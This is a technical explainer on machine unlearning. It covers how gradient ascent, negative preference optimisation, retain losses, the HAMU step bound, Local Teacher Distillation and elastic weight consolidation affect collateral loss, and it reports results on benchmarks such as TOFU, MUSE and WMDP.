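# Regularisation that protects other capabilities during fine-tuning, and whether it prevents collateral loss in machine unlearning

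## Fine-tuning, forgetting and unlearning

Fine-tuning trains an existing neural network further on a smaller set of new examples to teach it a skill, a style or some facts. This often damages other abilities unintentionally. Regularisation limits the damage by using penalties or constraints to restrict how the network changes. Machine unlearning uses the same kind of further training to remove something from a model, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for building a weapon. Unlearning also damages things it should leave alone, which is usually called collateral loss. One might hope that the regularisers that work in ordinary fine-tuning will prevent this loss too.

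### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. In a language model the input is a piece of text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $p(y|x;\theta)$ for the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each given the text before it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example:

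$$\ell(y|x;\theta) = -\log p(y|x;\theta)$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the right answer a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The lack of an upper limit is harmless in ordinary training but very harmful in unlearning.

Training lowers the average loss $L$ over a set of examples by small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

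$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and needs far less. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, took Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, through five passes over 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. On ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, the model went from 0.36 to 0.98.

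Nothing in the update rule refers to what the model knew before, and the same weights serve many pieces of knowledge at once. For a small step on new data, the loss on old data changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss goes up. The old examples are no longer in the training data, so nothing pushes it back down. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 with a small network that first learned to add one to single digits and then to add two. A single round of training on the twos spoiled its answers on the ones. In a second experiment, the network easily learned two lists of paired items when it saw them together, but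 lost the first when it saw them in sequence. The network had enough capacity for both lists, so the loss came from training on one without the other.

### Where a regulariser can act

A regulariser is usually an extra term added to the training loss, giving $L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$, where $R$ is large when the model has changed in an unwanted way and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Regularisation can be applied in four places.

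A regulariser can act on the weights, the outputs, the activations or the update. When it acts on the weights, $R$ grows as they move away from their old values, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes more heavily for the weights that matter most to the old behaviour. When it acts on the outputs, the weights can change freely as long as the model's probabilities on chosen prompts stay close to the old ones, usually measured by KL divergence. Activations are the vectors that the network computes between input and output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) holds them steady on harmless text while scrambling them on text to forget. Methods that act on the update remove the part of each step that lies along protected directions before taking it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds an unlearning method this way, using projection into a null space,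 which is the set of directions along which a change leaves the protected quantities as they were.

A penalty on the weights affects everything the model does, including things nobody thought to list. Penalties on outputs or activations directly constrain the model only on the chosen examples, so protection elsewhere depends on how well their effect generalises.

### What unlearning asks for

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define the task as removing the influence of chosen targets, and the abilities that go with them, while preserving performance on everything else. In its textbook form the task starts from a training set $D$. The forget set $D_f$ is the part of $D$ that the model should lose, and the retain set $D_r$ is all the rest. If $A$ is the original training procedure, the ideal result is the model with weights

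$$\theta_{\text{retr}} = A(D_r)$$

that is, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) treats this retrained reference as the definition of exact unlearning. It settles by construction what should go and what should stay: whatever a model would have learned anyway, from the remaining data, it may keep.

Hardly any of this holds literally for large language models. Retraining is too expensive, and nobody can find every passage in the training data that taught the model a given fact. The forget set is therefore often a collection of texts or questions that represent the target and need not come from the training data. The retain set is a small sample of what the model should keep. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the facts to forget form a finite list, while nobody can write down everything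 else the model knows and should keep. One of their test cases is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A model that has forgotten the disaster should still know when Challenger first flew and what happened to its sister ship Columbia. It should also know the depth of the unrelated Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor.

The retrained reference model invents answers about people it was not trained on, which affects how unlearning scores should be read. Maini and colleagues approximated this reference with less compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the retain data only. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined that model's answers to questions about authors it had not been trained on. GPT-4o classed 74% of the answers as hallucinations, but the answers' average ROUGE against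 the true answers was still 0.41, because a fluent guess shares many words with the truth. A model that scores near zero after unlearning has therefore overshot the reference. Yuan and colleagues argue, however, that a person asking for deletion would not want fluent inventions.

### The combined objective

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

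The forget loss is low when the model performs badly on the forget set or responds to it in some other way. The retain loss is low when the model still performs well on the retain set. The most common form of retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on retain examples. Another common form is a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on those examples close to its original outputs. Both are regularisers in the sense given above. Liu and colleagues gave this formula in 2024, and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* still describes it as the typical objective in 2026.

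*BLUR* (2025) writes out the step that follows from it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \nabla L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{retain}} \right)$$

Each step is therefore the sum of two vectors, one for each loss, and $\lambda$ scales the protective one. Both losses can fall together when the vectors point in unrelated directions, but when they oppose each other, the step follows the larger one. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the protection, which Liu and colleagues allow when no retain set is available.

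No theory gives the right $\lambda$, so researchers tune it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a retain weight of 5 to remove half of the authors in the TOFU dataset and 12 to remove nine tenths. The retain term also adds computation. Maini and colleagues limited this by drawing one random retain example for each forget example, so the computation grows with the size of the forget set rather than the retain set.

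The forget loss comes in two broad kinds. Some methods use the ordinary prediction loss to train the model towards a replacement answer, such as "I don't know". Others train it away from the true answer without specifying what it should produce instead.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

The plainest way of pushing away is gradient ascent (GA). It runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the prediction loss where ordinary training would lower it. As a quantity to minimise, it reads

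$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log p(y|x;\theta)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forget set. The reasoning is that descent on these examples put the knowledge in, so ascent should approximately take it out.

Gradient ascent can keep lowering $\log p$ without limit, because it goes to minus infinity as the probability $p$ of the true answer goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple classifier, in which the gradient for the true label has size $(1-p)$ times the input. In ordinary training $p$ rises towards one, so the factor $(1-p)$ shrinks to zero and learning slows down. Under gradient ascent $p$ falls, so the factor grows, from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001. The gradient factor is therefore largest on examples the model has already forgotten, and it stays large for as long as training lasts.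 The resulting updates change weights that other knowledge also uses.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a logistic regression model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. On TOFU they observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness dropped quickly to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Its resemblance to the retrained reference on the forget set improved briefly and then declined. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, this resemblance peaked at the sixth gradient step, and adding a retain loss prevented neither the early peak nor the decline. This can happen because the retain loss cannot fall below zero but the ascent term can fall without limit, so a fixed $\lambda$ does not guarantee that the sum stays bounded. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found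 the same overshoot among its baselines on TOFU. Most of what those baselines wrote was nonsense, so its word overlap with the forgotten answers was far lower than the retrained model's.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from direct preference optimisation, a way of training on pairs of answers of which people prefer one, and keeps only the dispreferred half. The forget answers take that role:

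$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y|x;\theta)}{p(y|x;\theta_0)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive number chosen beforehand. The added 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor at zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by a weight,

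$$W = \frac{2\,p(y|x;\theta)^{\beta}}{p(y|x;\theta)^{\beta} + p(y|x;\theta_0)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, $W$ is 1, and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. $W$ shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, but slowly at the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$. The answer must become ten billion times less likely before $W$ drops to about 0.18. For an answer of twenty tokens, this takes only about a threefold drop in the probability of each token. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

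The weights still drift under NPO, though in the logistic model the drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tried that came statistically close to the retrained reference while largely preserving the model's usefulness. NPO improves on gradient ascent because the lower bound on its forget loss prevents runaway divergence, but that bound does not control what else the model loses. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and novels, and found that NPO removed the target text and knowledge effectively but sharply reduced performance on the retain set.

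### When forgetting is the goal

Forgetting is an unwanted side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. The new skill and the old ones are compatible in principle, since McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both lists when it was trained on them at once. A regulariser that preserved every old behaviour exactly would be ideal, as long as it left enough freedom to learn the new one.

Unlearning aims to remove one of the old model's behaviours, but a penalty for departing from the old model is lowest when nothing has been forgotten. A strong enough penalty stops unlearning altogether. The regulariser therefore opposes part of the intended change, and someone has to specify which part of the old model it should not protect. The retain set does this only through examples, while the penalty acts on weights that the target shares with related knowledge. If knowledge of the Challenger disaster, the target,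 depends on much the same weights as knowledge of the Columbia disaster, holding those weights still to protect the second also helps to preserve the first. Success in ordinary fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a regulariser will work for unlearning.

### The test sets

Five benchmarks supply most of the evidence on collateral loss. In two of them, TOFU and MUSE, a model is first trained on new material and then has to forget it, which makes it practical to retrain a reference model without that material. TOFU has 20 question-and-answer pairs on each of 200 fictitious authors, and the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. MUSE has a news part, with BBC articles from after August 2023, and a books part, in which the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the information about them in a fan encyclopaedia. Peleg and colleagues object that training a model on material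 in order to remove it does not capture how a target is intertwined with the rest of a deployed model's knowledge.

The WMDP and RWKU benchmarks test the unlearning of knowledge that models already have from pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method now known as RMU, together with four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The usual retain text is Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets 200 famous real people. It supplies only the target's name and the model, with no forget or retain text, and tests for damage with more than 11,000 questions on neighbouring knowledge, found through the links on each person's Wikipedia page.

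MMLU predates all of these and was not designed for unlearning, but unlearning researchers use it to check general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25% on both MMLU and WMDP, so the ideal result is a WMDP score near 25% and an unchanged MMLU score.

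## How removing one piece of knowledge damages another

### The dot-product rule

A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights changes the loss on an example $z$ by approximately the dot product of that change with the gradient of the loss:

$$L(z;\theta+\Delta\theta) - L(z;\theta) \approx \nabla L(z)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Gradient ascent on a forget example $z_f$ makes the change $\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla L(z_f)$. Its effect on a retain example $z_r$ is therefore

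$$\Delta L(z_r) \approx \eta\,\nabla L(z_r)\cdot\nabla L(z_f)$$

For the forget example, the formula gives $\eta$ times the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative, so the forget loss goes up as intended. The retain loss also goes up if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In ordinary fine-tuning, harm occurs when the gradients point in broadly opposite directions.

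In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) also apply the rule in reverse. When the gradients align, an ordinary training step on the retain example also lowers the forget loss, so repairing one piece of knowledge partly restores the other. They estimate the approximation's error for a step's effect on the example used to compute it. The ratio of the neglected term to the term kept is at most half the learning rate times the largest curvature of the loss. This is under 1% per step with their learning rate of 0.0001 and a curvature below 200.

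A linear model shows where the dot product comes from. If the model predicts $x\cdot\theta$ and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for an example is its error $e$ times its input $x$, so

$$\nabla L(z_r)\cdot\nabla L(z_f) = e_r\,e_f\,(x_r\cdot x_f)$$

One part of the product measures how wrong the model is on each example, and the other measures how similar the examples are. A comparable split works for neural networks, where similarity is measured by how the outputs depend on the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, on MNIST handwritten digits, this similarity stays fairly stable during training while the error part changes. If the same holds during unlearning, which examples are most at risk is largely determined before unlearning starts.

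### The least damage one step can do

Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the average gradients over the forget set and the retain set. The usual weighted sum of two losses does not guarantee progress on either of them. Chen and colleagues instead fix the amount of forgetting that each step must achieve and look for the cheapest way to get it:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; g_r\cdot\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f\cdot\Delta\theta \ge Q \;\text{ and }\; \|\Delta\theta\|\le R$$

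At every step, hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU) minimises the first-order change in the retain loss under two constraints. The forget loss must rise by at least $Q$, and the step can be no longer than $R$, so that the first-order approximation holds. The problem has a solution when $Q \le R\|g_f\|$, because a step of length $R$ along the forget gradient $g_f$ raises the forget loss by $R\|g_f\|$, the largest rise possible under the approximation.

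The solution depends on the dot product $\kappa = g_r\cdot g_f$, which they call the hardness. For gradients of fixed length, the minimum cost never falls as $\kappa$ rises. Two thresholds divide the easy cases from the hard ones:

$$\kappa_1 = -\frac{Q\,\|g_r\|}{R} \qquad\qquad \kappa_2 = \|g_r\|\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - \frac{Q^2}{R^2}}$$

When $\kappa \le \kappa_1$, the gradients oppose each other so strongly that plain descent on the retain set already raises the forget loss by $Q$. The best update is then $-R\,g_r/\|g_r\|$, and the retain loss falls by the full $R\|g_r\|$.

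When $\kappa$ is above $\kappa_1$, the step has to spend some of its length on forgetting. Write $g_\perp = g_r - (\kappa/\|g_f\|^2)\,g_f$ for the part of the retain gradient at right angles to the forget gradient. The best update is

$$\Delta\theta^* = \frac{Q}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f \;-\; \sqrt{R^2-\frac{Q^2}{\|g_f\|^2}}\;\frac{g_\perp}{\|g_\perp\|}$$

The first term goes just far enough up the forget gradient to meet the quota. Pythagoras' theorem gives the length left over, and the second term uses all of it to lower the retain loss without affecting the forget loss. The dot product of this update with $g_r$ is the minimum cost:

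$$F^* = \frac{\kappa Q}{\|g_f\|^2} - \|g_\perp\|\sqrt{R^2-\frac{Q^2}{\|g_f\|^2}}$$

The last term contains $g_\perp$ rather than all of $g_r$ because the component of $g_r$ parallel to $g_f$ has no effect on what a step perpendicular to $g_f$ gains.

The cost is positive exactly when $\kappa > \kappa_2$. In that case, every step that meets the quota within length $R$ raises the average retain loss to first order, whatever algorithm produced it. For positively aligned gradients at an angle $\varphi$, this condition is $Q > R\|g_f\|\sin\varphi$. If the forget set and retain set are identical, the angle is zero and any forgetting raises the retain loss. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result for single directions within a weight matrix. In directions where the two gradients conflict significantly, an update that improves one objective must worsen the other.

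### A worked example

Take two gradients of length 1 and set $R = 1$. The hardness $\kappa$ is then simply the cosine of the angle between them, and the cost becomes

$$F^* = \kappa Q - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{1-Q^2}$$

With a cosine of 0.6 and a quota of 0.5, the first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.80 × 0.87, or about 0.69. The retain loss therefore changes by about −0.39. The table compares this with plain gradient ascent, which goes only as far as the quota requires.

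| Cosine | Quota $Q$ | Threshold $\kappa_2$ | Retain loss, plain ascent | Retain loss, best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.87 | +0.30 | −0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.87 | +0.48 | +0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.98 | +0.19 | −0.12 |

When the gradients have a cosine of 0.6, they overlap considerably and plain ascent does harm, but a better-chosen step avoids it entirely. At 0.95, with the same quota for how much the forget loss must rise per step, no step can avoid harm. Lowering the quota to 0.2 makes the harm avoidable again with the same gradients, so whether harm can be avoided depends on the rate of forgetting as well as the overlap. At this slower rate, raising the forget loss by a total of 1 takes five steps instead of two, and the gradients change along the way.

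With the same gradients and a fixed weight of $\lambda = 1$ on the retain loss, the combined objective steps along $g_f - g_r$. Scaled to length 1, this step raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss by the same amount, $\sqrt{(1-\kappa)/2}$, which is 0.45 at a cosine of 0.6 but only 0.16 at 0.95. The retain set is not harmed, but forgetting is about a third as fast at 0.95 as at 0.6, even though $\lambda$ is unchanged.

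### Limits of the theorem

The guarantee covers one step, and hardness changes from step to step. In an image experiment lasting 25 passes over the data, Chen and colleagues found that hardness increased as unlearning went on. They suggest that fewer and fewer directions improve both objectives at once. HAMU can stop when $\kappa$ passes $\kappa_2$, though in one of their runs it stopped slightly after the retain loss began to worsen.

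Curvature is missing too, and it matters most when the retain loss is at its minimum. There $g_r$ is zero, so $\kappa$ is zero and the first-order formula predicts no cost. But no step away from a minimum can lower the loss, and a step in any curved direction raises it. Chen and colleagues also derive a second-order version, which drops the limit on step length. If the retain loss has the same curvature $h > 0$ in every direction, damage is unavoidable when

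$$\kappa > \|g_r\|\,\|g_f\| - hQ$$

At the minimum, this holds for every positive quota. If $hQ$ is large enough, it holds even for opposed gradients. The general version needs the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the retain loss, which is far too large to compute and invert for a language model.

The theorem also concerns the average retain gradient, so the loss on individual examples can still rise. If a step lowers the loss on nine retain examples by 0.1 each and raises it by 0.5 on a tenth, the average falls by 0.04 and the step counts as harmless under the theorem. The average also omits knowledge that no retain example represents.

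### How HAMU performs

Chen and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a small image classifier called ResNet-20. The forget set began as one whole class. They then replaced a growing share of it with images drawn at random from the rest of the training data, which made it more like the retain set. The estimated hardness had a correlation of 0.99 with that share.

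With a single class to forget, HAMU and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, both improved both objectives. With three quarters of the forget set swapped, only HAMU still made appreciable progress on one objective without harming the other. With all of it swapped, no method separated the two losses. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) explains why a random forget set is so hard. A model retrained without randomly chosen examples should do as well on them as on any unseen test data, and pushing performance on them below that level inevitably harms test performance too.

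For language models, Chen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and a variant of the TOFU dataset, with 400 question-and-answer pairs to forget and 3,600 to keep. Adding paraphrases of the forget pairs to the retain set raised the average hardness by about half. The table gives results after three passes of unlearning, without the paraphrases. HAMU-Q is the version described above. HAMU-U sets a minimum improvement on the retain set and forgets as much as it can within that limit. SCRUB pushes the outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Accuracy is the share of answer tokens predicted correctly, and utility is a TOFU summary score.

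| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.7% | 92.4% | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 48.5% | 76.9% | 0.19 |
| SCRUB | 56.2% | 87.8% | 0.58 |
| HAMU-Q | 75.4% | 97.6% | 0.91 |
| HAMU-U | 66.3% | 93.1% | 0.79 |

Only the two HAMU versions improved the model on both sets; two methods that project conflicting gradients did not. But both HAMU versions also forgot less than the baselines in the table, so the comparison does not hold forgetting strength constant. The rise in retain accuracy comes partly from further training on the retain set, since plain fine-tuning on that set reached 99.7%. The rise is therefore little evidence about knowledge outside the retain set.

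HAMU-Q's advantage is clearer on one privacy test, a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on a given text. The ideal score is 0.5, no better than chance. HAMU-Q lowered the score from 0.999 to 0.55, while gradient difference and SCRUB overshot to about 0.2, which is low enough to distinguish the forgotten texts from unseen ones. Gradient ascent scored 0.45 but left the model useless.

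The image experiments also show how much the theory depends on good gradient estimates and a small total change to the model's parameters. With batches of 512 images, HAMU-Q kept 88.8% accuracy on the retain set and cut accuracy on the forget set to 18.1%. With batches of 128, it took four times as many steps on noisier gradients. Accuracy on the forget set fell to zero, but accuracy on the retain set also dropped, to 72.7%.

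### Damage concentrates near the forget set

An average retain loss does not show which examples unlearning has harmed. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference on each example. They find that the harm is concentrated in examples close to the forget set in the model's internal representation, and they call this localised collateral forgetting. When they removed the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier, the other digits lost more accuracy the closer they were to 9. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, report the same pattern in language models.

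In linear regression Dolgova and Stich derive the effect exactly, up to a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose the model must forget one example with input $x_f$, and let $e_f$ be its prediction error there before unlearning. With the full squared error as the loss, each ascent step multiplies that error by a factor $a = 1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. The same step shifts the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ by $2\eta\,(x_q\cdot x_f)$ times the current error on $x_f$. After $T$ steps, these shifts add up to

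$$(a^T-1)\,\frac{x_q\cdot x_f}{\|x_f\|^2}\,e_f$$

Squaring this and averaging over the random noise in the data, which has variance $\sigma^2$, gives the expected loss on $x_q$ in excess of the retrained model's:

$$\text{excess}(x_q) \approx \sigma^2\,(a^T-1)^2\,\frac{(x_q\cdot x_f)^2}{\|x_f\|^4}$$

Retained examples differ here only in their overlap with the deleted example, $x_q\cdot x_f$, and halving that overlap cuts the damage to a quarter. The damage grows exponentially with the number of gradient ascent steps.

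The excess grows with the square of the overlap, whereas the effect given by the dot-product rule is linear in the overlap. For a single example, the linear effect can raise or lower the loss, depending on whether the model's errors on the two examples have the same sign. In a large dataset these errors are almost uncorrelated, so the linear effects nearly cancel on average, but the squared effect remains because it is always harmful.

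### Why training on the retain set does not repair it

Dolgova and Stich study whether continued training on the retain set undoes this damage after random labelling, which trains the model on the forget examples with a fresh coin-flip label at every step. Their model is logistic regression, which multiplies the input by the weights to get a score and converts that score to a probability, with zero corresponding to 50%. The model has at least as many weights as there are examples, so it can fit them all.

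If training uses only the random labels, the discrepancy on a retained example depends on how much of its input lies along the forget examples. Adding a little weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, makes the expected scores drift towards zero for every input, whatever the retrained model would predict.

Now add the true labels of the whole retain set. As the weight decay becomes negligible, the model's scores on the retained examples come to agree with the retrained model's. This agreement does not extend to new inputs. Any new input in the space that the training inputs span is a sum of a retained part and a forgotten part:

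$$x_q = X_R^\top v_R + X_F^\top v_F$$

Here the rows of $X_R$ and $X_F$ are the retained and forgotten inputs, and $v_R$ and $v_F$ say how much of each goes into $x_q$. The model is linear, so its score on $x_q$ is the same mixture of its scores on the training examples. Retain training has fixed the first part correctly, but the coin-flip labels have set the second part to zero. The unlearned score therefore differs from the retrained one by

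$$-\,\theta_{\text{retr}}\cdot X_F^\top v_F$$

A retained example has no forgotten part, so for it the difference vanishes.

For example, suppose a model with two weights has one retained input, $(1, 0)$, with a score of 2, and one forgotten input, $(0.8, 0.6)$. The smallest weights that fit the retained example are $(2, 0)$, so the retrained model gives the forgotten input a score of 1.6. Random labelling with full retain training keeps the retained input's score at 2 but forces the forgotten input's score to 0, which gives weights of about $(2, -2.67)$. This also changes the score of a new input halfway between the two, $(0.9, 0.3)$. The retrained model scores it 1.8, a probability of 86%, while the unlearned model scores it 1.0, a probability of 73%. A test on the retain set would not detect this difference, because both models give the retained input the same score.

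The problem in this example is the target of 0 for the forgotten input. Increasing the weight on the retain loss cannot fix it, because that loss is already at its minimum.

### How a retain loss redirects the damage

A retain loss does change which examples are at risk. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, solve linear regression for several unlearning methods at their end points, where the losses have settled. For pure gradient ascent, the effect on other examples depends on the raw inner product. For gradient difference, the inner product gives way to what they call retain cross-leverage:

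$$x_r^\top H_r^{-1} x_f$$

where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss. The inverse shrinks overlap along directions that many retained examples use, because moving along them would cost a lot of retain loss. It magnifies overlap along directions that few of them use. If the curvature is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, the same overlap counts a hundred times more in the second. A retain loss therefore gives the least protection where the retain set has little to say.

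The solution for negative preference optimisation has the same cross-leverage. The method changes how much weight each forget example gets, but not how the disturbance reaches the rest. Zhao and colleagues find that reweighting and projection change the gap between the unlearned model and the retrained one, but do not in general remove it.

The formula was tested on small networks close to the retrained reference. When an MNIST model had to forget a whole digit by gradient difference, predictions from cross-leverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes on retained examples, compared with 0.59 for the raw inner product. The evidence is much weaker for a language model with about a billion weights. Scores computed before unlearning had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.49 with how much each retained example was later disturbed. Ranking the examples by their loss or gradient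 size works about as well, and the scores could not predict how large the damage would be.

### Local Teacher Distillation

The calculation with two weights suggests a remedy: give the forgotten input the score that a retrained model would give it. Because training that model would defeat the purpose, Dolgova and Stich approximate its predictions with a much smaller one, in a method they call Local Teacher Distillation:

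1. Pass all training images through the original network and take the vector from its last layer before the output.
2. Average these vectors over the forget set and find the 1,000 retained images most similar to the average.
3. Train a small new network, the teacher, on those images and their true labels. It never sees the forget set.
4. Let the teacher assign class probabilities to each forget image, and keep the three highest.
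5. Train the original network on the retain set with its true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

The main test uses CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, and a larger classifier, ResNet-56, which must forget half of its training images of couches. A model retrained without those images still recognises 47.4% of them, because it has learned from the other couches, so the goal is to match that figure rather than reach zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Influence unlearning estimates in one calculation how the weights would differ without the deleted data.

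| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Unseen couches | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Random labelling | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Influence unlearning scores less than a point from the retrained model on the whole test set, but it lost 25 points on the couches it should have kept. The problem is more severe with gradient ascent, which leaves a model that recognises the deleted couches slightly better than the retained ones. Local Teacher Distillation comes much closer to the retrained model on both the deleted and retained couches, and took 227 seconds, against 1,559 for retraining.

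The result is less clear for unseen couches, which are the hard case under the theory. The new method scores 6.6 points below the retrained model, while random labelling scores within a point of the retrained model. But random labelling led to far less forgetting, and the model still recognised 73.2% of the deleted images. The close match may therefore come from weak forgetting rather than good targets.

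The choice of neighbours strongly affects the result. When the teacher learned from 1,000 random retained images, it recognised almost none of the deleted couches, and the final model recognised only 20.0% of them. Using the neighbours' labels directly, without a teacher, gave a figure of 67.1%, which was too high. With a teacher built on the original network's internal vectors, the final model still recognised 99.4% of the deleted couches, because those vectors already contained what the model was supposed to forget.

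Dolgova and Stich repeated the test on five other classes. Across four overall measures, their method, Local Teacher Distillation, was closest to retraining every time. On the affected class alone, it came first in three cases and second in two. Deleting 90% of the couches was harder. The retrained model recognised 98.8% of the few couches that remained in the training data, but Local Teacher Distillation recognised 75.6%. It also went too far on the deleted couches, recognising 11.4% where the retrained model recognised 17.2%.

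All these tests use image classifiers, and the main ones use forget sets of very similar images. The method needs the retained examples nearest the target and a teacher that has never learned the target. Both are easy to get with a labelled set of photographs, but much harder to get for a fact that a language model learned in pretraining. The goal also differs when the target is hazardous knowledge. A model retrained without the target can still make a good guess from related material. That is the right result for a deleted image of a couch, but for hazardous knowledge it could be what unlearning is meant to prevent.

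## Penalties on changes to the weights

Local Teacher Distillation protects a model by giving it better target answers for the forget examples. A penalty on weight changes leaves the target answers unchanged and limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. It can do this without retain examples during unlearning.

### Distance from the starting weights

The plain L2 penalty is half the sum of the squared changes to the weights. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ since unlearning began, then

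$$R_{\text{L2}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Delta_i^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the pull grows in proportion to the distance.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set. A small change raises that loss by about $g\cdot\Delta$, the forget gain. The change that maximises the gain minus $\lambda$ times the penalty is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{g_i}{\lambda}$$

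This is an ordinary gradient ascent step with a different length. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the step but doesn't change its direction. To this approximation, a plain L2 penalty protects other knowledge only by reducing how much is unlearned, much as stopping earlier would.

The penalty does stop gradient ascent from moving the weights indefinitely. In a logistic model, the log-probability of the forgotten answer falls at most in proportion to the distance the weights move, while the penalty grows with the square of that distance. Past some point the penalty outweighs any further gain, so the weights settle.

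### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed EWC in 2017 to protect the weights that matter most to old behaviour. The derivation starts from a second-order approximation of the loss on the old data around the old weights $\theta_0$:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta + \frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

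If training on the old data has finished, the gradient is close to zero and the middle term drops out. The damage is then $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss. For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight, and replaces each entry with the weight's Fisher information:

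$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x;\theta_0)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The replacement is exact on average when the model's probabilities match the data, because the expected squared gradient then equals the expected second derivative of the loss. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0+\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

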